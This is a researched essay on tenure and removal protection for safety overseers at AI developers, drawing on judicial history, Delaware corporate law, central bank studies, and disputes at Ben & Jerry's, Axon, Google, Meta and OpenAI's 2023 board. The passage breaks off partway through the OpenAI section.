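# Fixed terms and removal protection for safety overseers inside AI developers

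## Judicial tenure and its equivalents in company law

Fixed terms set how long a person holds an office, and removal protection restricts how others can end that tenure early. Judges are the best-known example of people with such protection. In AI governance, the question is whether similar rules can protect safety overseers, meaning the directors, trustees, committee members, employees or outside evaluators whose job includes checking an AI developer's decisions on safety grounds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has given that job to the board of a nonprofit that controls its business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

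Overseers have reason to go easy on people who can dismiss them. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a new model and a safety committee has the power to delay it. If the chief executive can replace the committee next month, every member knows that delaying the release may lose them their seat, and the chief executive may never have to replace anyone. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a record without dismissals whether a committee is independent or intimidated. The same applies when employees or investors have the power to dismiss.

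### How judges came by their protection

In England, Charles I agreed under pressure in 1642 to appoint judges "during good behaviour", meaning for as long as they did not misconduct themselves. In 1668 the Crown went back to appointments "during pleasure", which the king could end at any time. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Overview of the judiciary*, Charles II then sacked 11 judges in the last 11 years of his reign, and James II sacked 12 in three years. The common law courts had only 12 judges in total at the restoration of the monarchy in 1660.

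The *Act of Settlement, 1701*, which fixed the Protestant succession to the throne, also provided that once the crown passed to the new line, judges would hold their commissions during good behaviour and draw settled salaries. Both Houses of Parliament acting together could ask for a judge's removal. The clause lists no grounds, so on paper Parliament could remove a judge for any reason, but the king could no longer do so alone. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judges and Parliament* records a single use of the power, in 1830, against Sir Jonah Barrington, an Irish admiralty judge who had misappropriated litigants' money. No English High Court or Court of Appeal judge has ever lost office this way. The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, can remove the lower-ranking circuit and district judges, but only if the Lord Chief Justice agrees.

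The American founders adopted the English rule on tenure and strengthened it. Under Article III of the U.S. Constitution, federal judges hold office during good behaviour, and Congress may not reduce their pay while they serve. Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure in *The Federalist 78* (1788), arguing that periodic appointments, "however regulated, or by whomsoever made", would be fatal to judges' independence. If the executive or the legislature controlled reappointment, judges would defer to whichever branch held the power. If both branches had a say, judges would avoid offending either, and if the people chose, judges would seek popularity. Hamilton also argued that few people have both the learning and the integrity for the work, and that fewer still would leave a lucrative practice for a temporary post.

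*The Federalist 79*, published the same day, covers judges' pay and removal. "A power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will", Hamilton wrote, and some states had already shown that a vague promise of "permanent" salaries left legislatures room for evasion. Congress could raise a sitting judge's pay, since inflation might otherwise make it worthless over a lifetime, but could never lower it. The prospect of a raise could still influence a judge, which Hamilton did not discuss. A judge could be removed only if the House of Representatives impeached him for misconduct and the Senate convicted him. Hamilton opposed even a power to remove judges who had become incapable, arguing that nobody can measure mental decline reliably and that rivals would abuse any attempt to do so.

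Two parts of this argument apply poorly to companies. First, Hamilton opposed renewable terms of any length, so a safety overseer with a three-year term and a chance of reappointment has a protection he thought worthless for judges. A single long term without renewal is closer to what he wanted, though the overseer may still be thinking about the next job. Second, Hamilton thought permanent tenure was safe because courts control neither troops nor money and can only give judgment. A company's board hires and fires the chief executive and directs the business, so an entrenched board that is wrong can do much more damage than an entrenched judge. An overseer with only a veto, or only a right to inspect and report, fits the judicial model better.

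### Five devices, and what staggering buys

What people loosely call judicial independence is a bundle of separate devices, and an organisation can adopt some without the others:

- Length of term. A longer term means fewer occasions on which the overseer needs somebody's favour.
- Grounds for removal. Removal for cause means dismissal only on stated grounds such as misconduct or incapacity; removal without cause needs no grounds. A good deal depends on who decides whether the grounds exist, and on whether disagreement over policy can count as one.
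- Protected pay. A salary that others can cut works as a threat even where dismissal is impossible.
- Control of appointment and renewal. Whoever picks the next overseer can wait out the present one.
- Difficulty of changing the rules. All the other protections last only as long as the document that contains them.

Suppose a safety panel has five members and the chief executive decides who gets a new term. If one seat expires each year, the chief executive needs three expiries to replace a majority, which takes three years, or a little over two if the first expiry is imminent. If all five seats expire annually, one year is enough. In general, if a panel has an odd number of seats *n* and *k* of them expire each year, replacing a majority takes (*n* + 1)/(2*k*) annual rounds of expiries, rounded up.

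The three-year delay is a best case for the panel, since it assumes that all five members oppose the chief executive. If two already agree with the chief executive, replacing one opponent turns the vote, and that opponent's term may be the first to expire. Staggering also doesn't help a member whose term is about to expire. The delay disappears if the chief executive can remove members without cause, since all five can then be dismissed at once, or can enlarge the panel, since six friendly new members would outvote the original five. Staggered terms therefore give members time to object, warn others or find allies only if the chief executive lacks these other powers.

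### Who can remove a director in Delaware

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so the law on removing their directors starts with section 141(k) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*. Under this basic rule, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the entire board, with or without cause. The table shows how the rule changes with legal form.

| Legal form | Who can remove the overseer | Is cause necessary? | Who chooses the successor |
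|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company board | Majority of voting shares | No | Stockholders, every year |
| Staggered board | Majority of voting shares | Yes, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise | Stockholders, for part of the board each year |
| Directors whom one class of stock elects | Holders of that class, where there is no cause | No | Holders of that class |
| Self-perpetuating nonprofit board | The corporation's members, often the directors themselves | No, unless its own rules require it | Sitting directors |
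| Public benefit corporation | The same people as in any other company | Same as in any other company | Stockholders |
| Purpose trust | Whoever the trust agreement names, or a court | The agreement settles it; a court needs grounds | Whoever the trust agreement names |

The first row omits fellow directors because they cannot remove a colleague in an ordinary Delaware company. According to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*, the state's Court of Chancery confirmed this in *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), where it struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink the board. A chief executive who wants to remove a director must therefore persuade the stockholders or already control their votes. But a board creates its committees and sets their powers by resolution, and it can change them the same way. A director who leads a safety committee may therefore have a secure seat on the board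 but could easily lose the committee position.

The main exception to removal without cause is the staggered board, also called a classified board, whose seats come up for election in different years. Section 141(d) permits up to three classes of directors, each serving three years, and stockholders can then remove a director only for cause unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, provides otherwise. The three-class limit rules out the five-year stagger in the example above for ordinary Delaware directors. A five-seat board would have to divide two, two and one, so any two consecutive annual elections would cover a majority.

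A company also cannot keep annual elections for the whole board and add protection against dismissal. The board of VAALCO, an energy company, told dissident stockholders that any attempt to remove directors would be void because the company's certificate and bylaws allowed removal only for cause. In December 2015 Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery invalidated those provisions because VAALCO's board was not staggered, as Jones Day's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates For-Cause Removal Requirement for Unclassified Boards* (2016) recounts. Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires* gives only one other exception to stockholders' right to remove directors without cause, which is cumulative voting, where stockholders may cast all their votes for one candidate. A director then keeps the seat if the votes against removal would have been enough to elect that director. On a five-seat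 board, a little over one-sixth of the shares is enough. This protection does not apply if stockholders remove the whole board at once.

*Roven v. Cotter* suggests that a staggered board protects directors only until a majority of stockholders votes to end that protection, even in the middle of a term. Alfred Roven sat on the staggered board of Citadel Holding Corporation, and in May 1987 the stockholders re-elected him for three years. He fell out with the majority of the board, which in May 1988 recommended that stockholders amend the certificate to permit removal without cause and end the staggered terms, and then vote out all the sitting directors. Roven sued, arguing that his election had given him a right to all three years. Justice Moore (1988) ruled that a Delaware director elected for three years has no right to keep the seat once a majority of stockholders has properly voted to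 end the term. Moore described the choice between security for directors and accountability to owners as one for the stockholders to make.

It therefore matters whether a company puts its protections in its bylaws or its certificate. Stockholders can amend the bylaws on their own, but they can vote on an amendment to the certificate only after the board proposes it, so a board that wants to keep its staggered terms can refuse to propose one. But the majority of the board controls this power, so it did not help Roven, whose colleagues proposed the amendment, and would not help a safety-minded minority of directors on bad terms with the rest.

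Special classes of stock offer a different kind of protection. A certificate may give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors, and may set those directors' terms and even give them extra votes. Under section 141(k), only that class can then remove them without cause, however many shares everyone else owns. On the statute's wording, the stockholders as a whole can still remove them for cause. The directors have little independence from the class holder, just as ordinary directors have little from stockholders. If the class holder is itself a safety overseer, as Anthropic's trust is, that dependence is the purpose of the arrangement, and the question becomes how well the people who vote the special stock are protected.

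Nonprofits have no stockholders, so Section 141(j) applies the same rules to them with "members" in place of "stockholders", except where the certificate provides otherwise. Many nonprofits have a self-perpetuating board, whose directors choose their successors and also take the members' place. OpenAI's nonprofit board of 2023 was self-perpetuating. No investor can vote out the directors of such a board, but they lack the protection that company directors have from one another, because a majority can normally remove the minority without cause. This leaves the board vulnerable to a split, or to outsiders with enough leverage to persuade some directors to replace the others.

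A public benefit corporation gives its directors no extra protection from removal. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. This duty gives directors a defence when they sacrifice profit for safety, but stockholders who dislike the balance can still vote them out under section 141(k), like any other directors. The people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot vote or sue over the balance. Delaware allows only stockholders to bring that claim, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

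In a purpose trust, trustees hold property to serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Trustees have no electorate, so the trust agreement sets nearly all the terms: how long they serve, who picks new ones, who can dismiss them and on what grounds, and who can go to court if they neglect the purpose. A court can also remove a trustee for reasons such as a serious breach of duty. Of all the Delaware forms, the purpose trust can copy judicial tenure most closely. But a trust oversees a company through stock, and the stock's powers come from the company's certificate of incorporation. Even if the trustees cannot be dismissed, others may vote to change what their shares can do. A vote that changes or ends an overseer's powers without the overseer's consent is called an override.

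Pay gets the least attention. Section 141(h) lets the board set directors' pay unless the certificate or bylaws restrict it, and nothing in section 141 resembles the constitutional ban on cutting a judge's salary. That may not matter much to the board as a whole, but a dissenting minority can be outvoted on its own pay.

### Legal tenure and actual tenure

All of this concerns legal tenure, which is how long the rules let an overseer serve. Actual tenure can be much shorter, because people resign under pressure, as a courtesy, or because they have lost an argument. AI developers have had too few overseers for statistics to be of much use, but economists have been measuring the gap between legal and actual tenure at central banks for decades. The comparison is fair because a central bank governor has to resist a government that often wants cheap credit now and, in many countries, also appoints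 the governor.

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. It builds a legal index of independence by scoring central bank charters on 16 features, each from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most). A fifth of the total weight goes to features of the governor's tenure, which are similar to the devices described above. A term of more than eight years scores 1, and a term under four years scores 0. A charter that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and one that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0. The remaining features cover who sets monetary policy, how strongly the charter commits the bank to stable prices, and how far the government may borrow from it.

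Their other main measure is how often governors changed, regardless of the law. Iceland averaged 0.03 changes a year and Argentina 0.93, or a new governor about every 13 months, although Argentina's legal term was four years. This required no breach of the law, because by tradition Argentine governors offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Across the sample, countries with longer legal terms had somewhat lower turnover, but the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7 percent of the variation. The rank correlation between the full legal index and turnover was practically zero.

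In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation, while turnover of governors was low everywhere and predicted little. In developing countries, the legal index did not predict inflation, but turnover predicted it strongly. The economists estimated that in developing countries an increase of half a change a year, such as from two new governors in ten years to seven, went with a rise in inflation from roughly 11 percent to 32 percent.

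When Cukierman and colleagues split up the index, they found that the limits on lending to the government, which restricted what the government could ask for, accounted for the industrial result. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal, the part of the law most like judicial tenure, made no significant contribution in either rich or poor countries. This does not prove that tenure rules are useless. The sample of industrial countries was small, the legal features overlapped, and hardly any of these governments replaced governors often, so the rules on dismissal had little to prevent.

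Turnover is also a flawed measure of independence. A governor may last for decades by being agreeable, and the three economists themselves suspected this had happened in some countries with very low turnover. Cause and effect also run both ways. In their data, high turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and high inflation predicted later turnover. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007), which covers 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, reports that governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high, around elections, and during political instability, which makes turnover a poor indicator of independence. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) reports that turnover often stops being significant once the analysis controls for other influences, and that where it is significant, the result depends on including countries with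 high inflation. The 1992 finding on turnover is therefore weaker than it first looked, though the Argentine example does not depend on any regression.

*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, a more recent International Monetary Fund study, covers 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000 and separates politically motivated appointments from the rest. Inflation was higher and more volatile under the political appointees, and professional forecasters tended to expect them to be softer on it. A government can make such an appointment without dismissing anyone if it waits for the sitting governor's term to end.

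## Earlier independent boards inside companies

A company usually writes the rules for its own overseers, so it can change them or abolish the office instead of waiting for a term to end, as a government might with a central bank governor. Four companies later clashed with boards of outsiders they had invited to check their decisions: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's (board created in 2000), the police equipment maker Axon (2018), Google (2019) and Facebook, now called Meta (2019). The Ben & Jerry's board had nothing to do with AI, but it had by far the strongest legal protection of the four, and its independent members still lost their seats.

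### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would look after the brand's social mission. The merger agreement, attached to the *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), gave the board 11 seats. Seven went to "Class I" directors, drawn at first from the old board; two went to nominees of an investor group called Meadowbrook Lane, one to a Unilever nominee and one to the chief executive. Directors served one-year terms, but each class chose its own candidates, and Unilever, as sole shareholder, had to elect them. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors requested it in writing.

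The Class I directors had one-year terms but controlled renewal themselves, so they formed a self-perpetuating body whose members could in principle serve for life. If Unilever had controlled renewal, the short term would have given them little protection. Unilever also could not dismiss a director on its own, even for misconduct, which made the protection stronger than a rule allowing removal for cause. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said of the deal, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", according to the directors' court brief, the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, has published.

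The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark. By the directors' account, it used these powers for two decades, preventing the closure of a Vermont plant and resisting cheaper ingredients. But Unilever appointed, paid and could dismiss the chief executive, and only had to consult the board first. The power to go to court was also narrow. Food Online (2000) reported that two of the directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

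The dispute began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the brand's Israeli rights to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, and the board sued in July 2022 to stop the deal (Fortune, 2022). The two sides settled that December, and Unilever promised to respect the board's authority. In a later letter, Ben & Jerry's independent board (2025) accused Unilever of freezing the directors' pay during the dispute.

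The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking four calls for a ceasefire in Gaza and of threatening to dismantle the board and sue individual members (Fortune, 2024). The directors also say Unilever pressured the chief executive, Dave Stever, whose job the merger agreement did not protect. They quote Peter ter Kulve as telling Stever in February 2024, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Ter Kulve took over the ice cream division around that time. Stever lost the post of chief executive in 2025. Unilever denies censoring anyone and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

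By then Unilever was preparing to spin off its ice cream business as a separate listed company, Magnum, with ter Kulve as chief executive. In October 2025 Magnum's chief lawyer sent the independent directors seven allegations against their chair, Anuradha Mittal, and asked how they would respond. They replied on December 3 that they unanimously refused to remove her. The spin-off took effect three days later. The directors say that between December 12 and 15 Magnum adopted new eligibility rules with a nine-year limit on service that counted years already served. Mittal, a director since 2008, lost her seat at once, and two others had to leave by the end of the year. The remaining directors had to sign a new code of conduct, which they say would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media.

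By late January 2026, six of the board's eight directors had gone. The two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum also refused to seat Chris Miller, a former head of the brand's activism whom the Class I directors had nominated. The directors say that ter Kulve called the appointment "excellent news", and that within a few days Magnum had amended the bylaws and ruled Miller out under them.

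Ben & Jerry's management said the new rules would "preserve and enhance" the brand's social mission and protect its integrity (Jha, 2025, *Ben & Jerry's changes board governance rules*). Limits on long service are common in corporate governance because long-serving directors may lose their detachment. Ter Kulve had made this argument to Mittal in January 2024, writing that more than ten years in the chair was outside good practice. In the same message, he suggested that resigning would free her to pursue her "political agenda", which makes it harder to see the later rule as a routine governance change.

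In counterclaims filed in September 2026, Magnum also accused Mittal of being abusive, putting friends on the board, and steering about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal rejects the accusations and is suing for defamation. Her fellow directors had called the seven earlier allegations, including the one about payments to her nonprofit, meritless. If the accusations are true, the removal clause protected a director who should have been removed, because only her fellow directors could remove her and they supported her. A clause that let a neutral arbitrator rule on misconduct would have let Magnum test its evidence without affecting the other directors.

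The legal dispute is over whether disqualifying a director is the same as removing one. The directors argue that Magnum promised not to remove them without a majority request, and that it cannot avoid this promise by changing the bylaws to make them ineligible. They add that most of the directors who lost their seats had served less than nine years. Magnum argues that it amended the bylaws lawfully and that the changes only codified existing requirements. The merger agreement defines "ineligible" directors and bars them, but the directors read it as setting no maximum length of service.

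On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). The directors had wide powers over the brand, and Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension with" the limits on its power to sue (Inklebarger, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, so the court has not yet decided whether Magnum broke the agreement.

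Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement. Cohen called them improper in an interview with Wells-Spackman (2026), *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. The foundation, which had received over $68 million from Unilever in 24 years, says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. According to Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, Magnum calls that account a "mischaracterization". The lawsuit continues, and the people the agreement was meant to protect have been off the board for most of a year.

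### Axon

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included law professors, technologists and civil liberties advocates. They could advise but not veto, and Axon paid the board's costs and could disband it. The members had no secure tenure, only a promise that Axon would consult them on sensitive products. This arrangement worked at first. In 2019 they advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off.

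In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones, linked to a network of surveillance cameras, to stop school shootings. The board had not reviewed this much larger plan. Smith argued that mass shootings called for urgent action and that a drone could disable an attacker in under a minute without killing anyone.

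Nine members, a clear majority, resigned within days. They objected to the drones, the constant surveillance, and Axon's decision to bypass the board. Axon paused the project at about the same time. Smith said the drone was still an idea and far from being a product, and expressed regret that the members had left before Axon could answer their technical questions.

Nobody had tried to dismiss the Axon board members who resigned, so job security would have changed nothing. Their resignations, along with wider public criticism, contributed to the pause, and in that sense achieved more than their vote had. But members can resign only once, and Axon could then choose their successors without their involvement.

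### Google

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The eight outside members were to meet four times before the end of the year and advise on questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google appointed them for 2019, which gave them a fixed term of sorts. The announcement contained no rules on dismissal and did not mention pay, and the council had no power to compel anything.

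One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On April 1, Google employees published a petition calling for her removal, citing her positions on transgender rights and immigration, and more than 2,000 signed it. Some employees also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, because Google's work on military AI had divided the staff the year before. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had already withdrawn from the council, saying it was not the right forum for him.

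Google closed the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company told the news site Vox that the council could not function as intended "in the current environment", and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. James wrote in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help and had met with hostility.

Google removed every member, although the petitioners had asked it to remove only one. A for-cause rule would, if anything, have made that outcome more likely, because political views would not have counted as cause and Google would have had no other way to satisfy the petitioners. The episode also shows that employees can threaten an overseer's position as much as executives can. These employees may have had a fair point about who was suited to the job, but they could raise it only after the appointments because Google had not consulted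 them earlier.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to leave up or take down posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Board members decide the cases, while separate trustees manage the board's money and are supposed to protect the members' independence. The company put $130 million into the irrevocable trust in 2019.

Members of Meta's Oversight Board have something close to judicial protection. Under Facebook's 2019 charter, they serve three-year terms, with a limit of three terms. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Changing the charter requires the consent of Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the members, so Meta could not do what Magnum did at Ben & Jerry's and rewrite the members' terms alone.

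The trustees are less secure. Under the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta appoints them for two years at first and then for renewable three-year terms. A majority of trustees can remove a colleague with or without cause. Meta can remove a trustee if anyone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or certain other wrongs, whether or not the accusation is true.

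Meta can also, more simply, direct a trustee to resign without cause during the last six months of any term or in the period just after a renewal. An amendment of December 22, 2025 appears to have lengthened the post-renewal period from six months to twelve, since the old and new figures run together in the published text as "sixtwelve (612) months". The table shows how this affects a trustee whose term is repeatedly renewed.

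| Months since first appointment | Earlier rule (six months after renewal) | December 2025 rule (twelve months after renewal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | Protected | Protected |
| 18–24 | Meta can direct resignation | Meta can direct resignation |
| 24–30 | Meta can direct resignation | Meta can direct resignation |
| 30–36 | Protected | Meta can direct resignation |
| 36–54 | Protected | Protected |
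| 54–60 | Meta can direct resignation | Meta can direct resignation |

Under the earlier rule, Meta could direct a trustee to resign during 12 months of a three-year term. It can now do so during 18 months, or half the term. If a trustee angers Meta during a protected period, the protection lapses within a year and a half. The agreement describes Meta's remaining powers as a way to protect the trust's purpose in exceptional circumstances, but Meta can direct a resignation even when circumstances are not exceptional.

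Other parts of the agreement are stronger. Trustees receive $200,000 a year, or $220,000 for the chair, adjusted for inflation, and a bank that acts as corporate trustee calculates and pays these fees. Only the trustees can propose changes to the agreement or to the policy on who is disqualified from serving, although Meta must consent. The other trustees decide whether a colleague is disqualified under that policy. Meta therefore cannot use the method that cleared the Ben & Jerry's board. One check has weakened, though. In 2023 every amendment also needed the bank's consent, according to the Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), but now only changes that would add to the bank's own duties need it.

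All six trustees who signed the 2023 deed were still in office in June 2025. This could be a sign of independence or of compliance, as it could be for long-serving central bank governors.

In its best-known case, in May 2021, the board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the U.S. Capitol, but criticised the company for making the suspension indefinite and told it to set a proper penalty. Facebook complied and set the suspension at two years. In January 2025, however, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct without first asking the board for an advisory opinion. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the old system had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship. In April the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

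Meta had not broken a binding commitment. The trust agreement records only that Meta intends to follow the Oversight Board's decisions on individual pieces of content, and the board's policy recommendations are advisory. The members kept their seats and pay while Meta made one of its largest policy changes in years without their involvement.

### Which endings could tenure rules have prevented?

These disputes include five ways of defeating an overseer, and some of the companies used more than one.

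| Method | Example | Could a fixed term have stopped it? | Could a for-cause rule have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Magnum disqualifies the chair of Ben & Jerry's and other directors | Yes, for directors still within their terms, if the owner could not alter the terms | Yes, if it also covered new eligibility rules |
| Abolition | Google closes its council | No, unless Google had also bound itself to keep the council open | No |
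| Resignation | Nine members leave Axon's board | No | No |
| Loss of funding | Magnum cuts off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | No | No |
| Being ignored | Axon announces armed drones; Meta changes its content rules | No | No |

Tenure rules directly address only dismissal, and the Ben & Jerry's case shows how an owner can get round even that protection. A fixed term in the original merger agreement might have served the directors better than open-ended service. If the agreement had set a nine-year maximum in 2000, Mittal would have left by 2017, but directors would have chosen her successor, and Magnum could not have used long service to justify removing board members in 2025. The agreement would still have needed a clause, enforceable by the directors in court, to stop the owner from changing the qualifications required of sitting directors.

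Resignations only partly fit the table, because people who expect dismissal often leave first. Some of the Ben & Jerry's directors had to resign or be disqualified, so a rule allowing removal only for cause might have kept them on the board if Magnum could not evade it. The Axon members left because the company had disregarded their advice, and more secure seats would not have made the company follow it.

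Protection against loss of funding has to come from money that the company has already handed over and cannot take back. Meta's trust provides better protection than the annual payments to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, but only until the money runs out. The trust agreement requires nobody to add more, except for certain insurance costs. An overseer who will need a new grant in three years has a reason to please the donor well before then, regardless of how long their term is.

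The easiest way for a company to escape oversight is to ignore the overseer, since this involves no dismissals and may attract little attention. The remedy is a power that the company cannot bypass, such as a veto over a product launch or a binding duty to wait for the overseer's opinion. This fits the evidence from central banks in industrial countries, where limits on lending mattered more than tenure rules. But a binding veto also gives a company more reason to remove the person who holds it. Ben & Jerry's directors had such a veto over products and marketing, and the company's owner made far more effort to remove them than Axon or Google needed to make with their advisers.

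## OpenAI's board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had more power than the overseers at Ben & Jerry's, Axon, Google or Meta. They controlled the company, could dismiss its chief executive, and had no stockholders who could vote them out. On November 17, 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

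The directors explained little at the time, and most of the detail comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves, which they denied. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The witnesses testified under oath, but few were neutral. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were defending their own decision. A third, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, still owned a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

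### A board with no investor above it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to raise money for computing power. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a set amount, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The caps were high. Microsoft invested $13 billion in three rounds between 2019 and 2023, and its target return was $92 billion, rising by 20 percent a year plus inflation from 2025, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*.

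OpenAI warned investors that its mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit and that it might never make one. The warning appeared on the first page of the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed an investment vehicle in the group. OpenAI's directors had the power to decide when the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches or surpasses human cognitive abilities. This mattered to Microsoft because its licence covered only technology from before that point, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), scholars of nonprofit law, describe a structure that put the charitable purpose first but still needed the board to oversee it.

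OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, includes the nonprofit's 2016 bylaws. Under those bylaws, the serving directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect directors, remove them or amend the bylaws. The directors held elections every year. As on other self-perpetuating boards, no outsider could remove a director, but the directors could remove a colleague at any time, with or without cause.

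The directors must have amended these bylaws at least once, because the board had nine members at the start of 2023 and the 2016 version allows at most seven. But the removal rule seems to have stayed the same, since *Non-profit motives* also describes a right to add or remove board members if a majority of directors agreed.

The 2016 rules made a surprise dismissal easy. When directors acted as members, a majority could decide by written consent, without a meeting or notice to the others. When they acted as the board, they needed either a meeting, normally with at least 48 hours' notice to every director, or every director's written consent. Suppose four of six directors want to dismiss a chief executive who also sits on the board and has one ally there. Acting as members, the four can first sign a consent removing the chief executive and the ally from the board. The four are then the whole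 board and can dismiss the chief executive by unanimous consent, all without telling either opponent beforehand.

Microsoft had no vote in these decisions, but its contracts gave it a great deal of influence. It supplied OpenAI's computing power, held an exclusive commercial licence to its technology, and could place 20 Microsoft employees at OpenAI. It also had the right to take part in major decisions that affected commercial use, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had insisted on access to OpenAI's know-how before the largest investment. In a 2022 email quoted by WIRED, he told colleagues that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny".

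McCauley joined the board in November 2018 and was "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's structure, which she thought could resist pressure from investors. She also testified that the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### Six directors, and a dispute over one of them

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board during 2023, according to a report on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. The board did not fill their seats, which left three insiders and three outsiders.

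| Director | Position outside the board | November 16–17 | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Lost job and board seat | Chief executive again, off the board until 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Lost board seat, then quit | President again, off the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Voted for dismissal | Left the board, stayed at OpenAI until May 2024 |
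| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for dismissal | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for dismissal | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | Voted for dismissal | Left the board |

The empty seats made the dismissal possible. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until the departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The four directors who removed Altman in November would have been one vote short of a majority on the nine-member board.

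By then the directors were also disputing whether Toner should stay on the board. In October 2023 she published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave, and at least once said he supported the idea. Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner should resign, but that director denied saying it, according to Field and Lopatto (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

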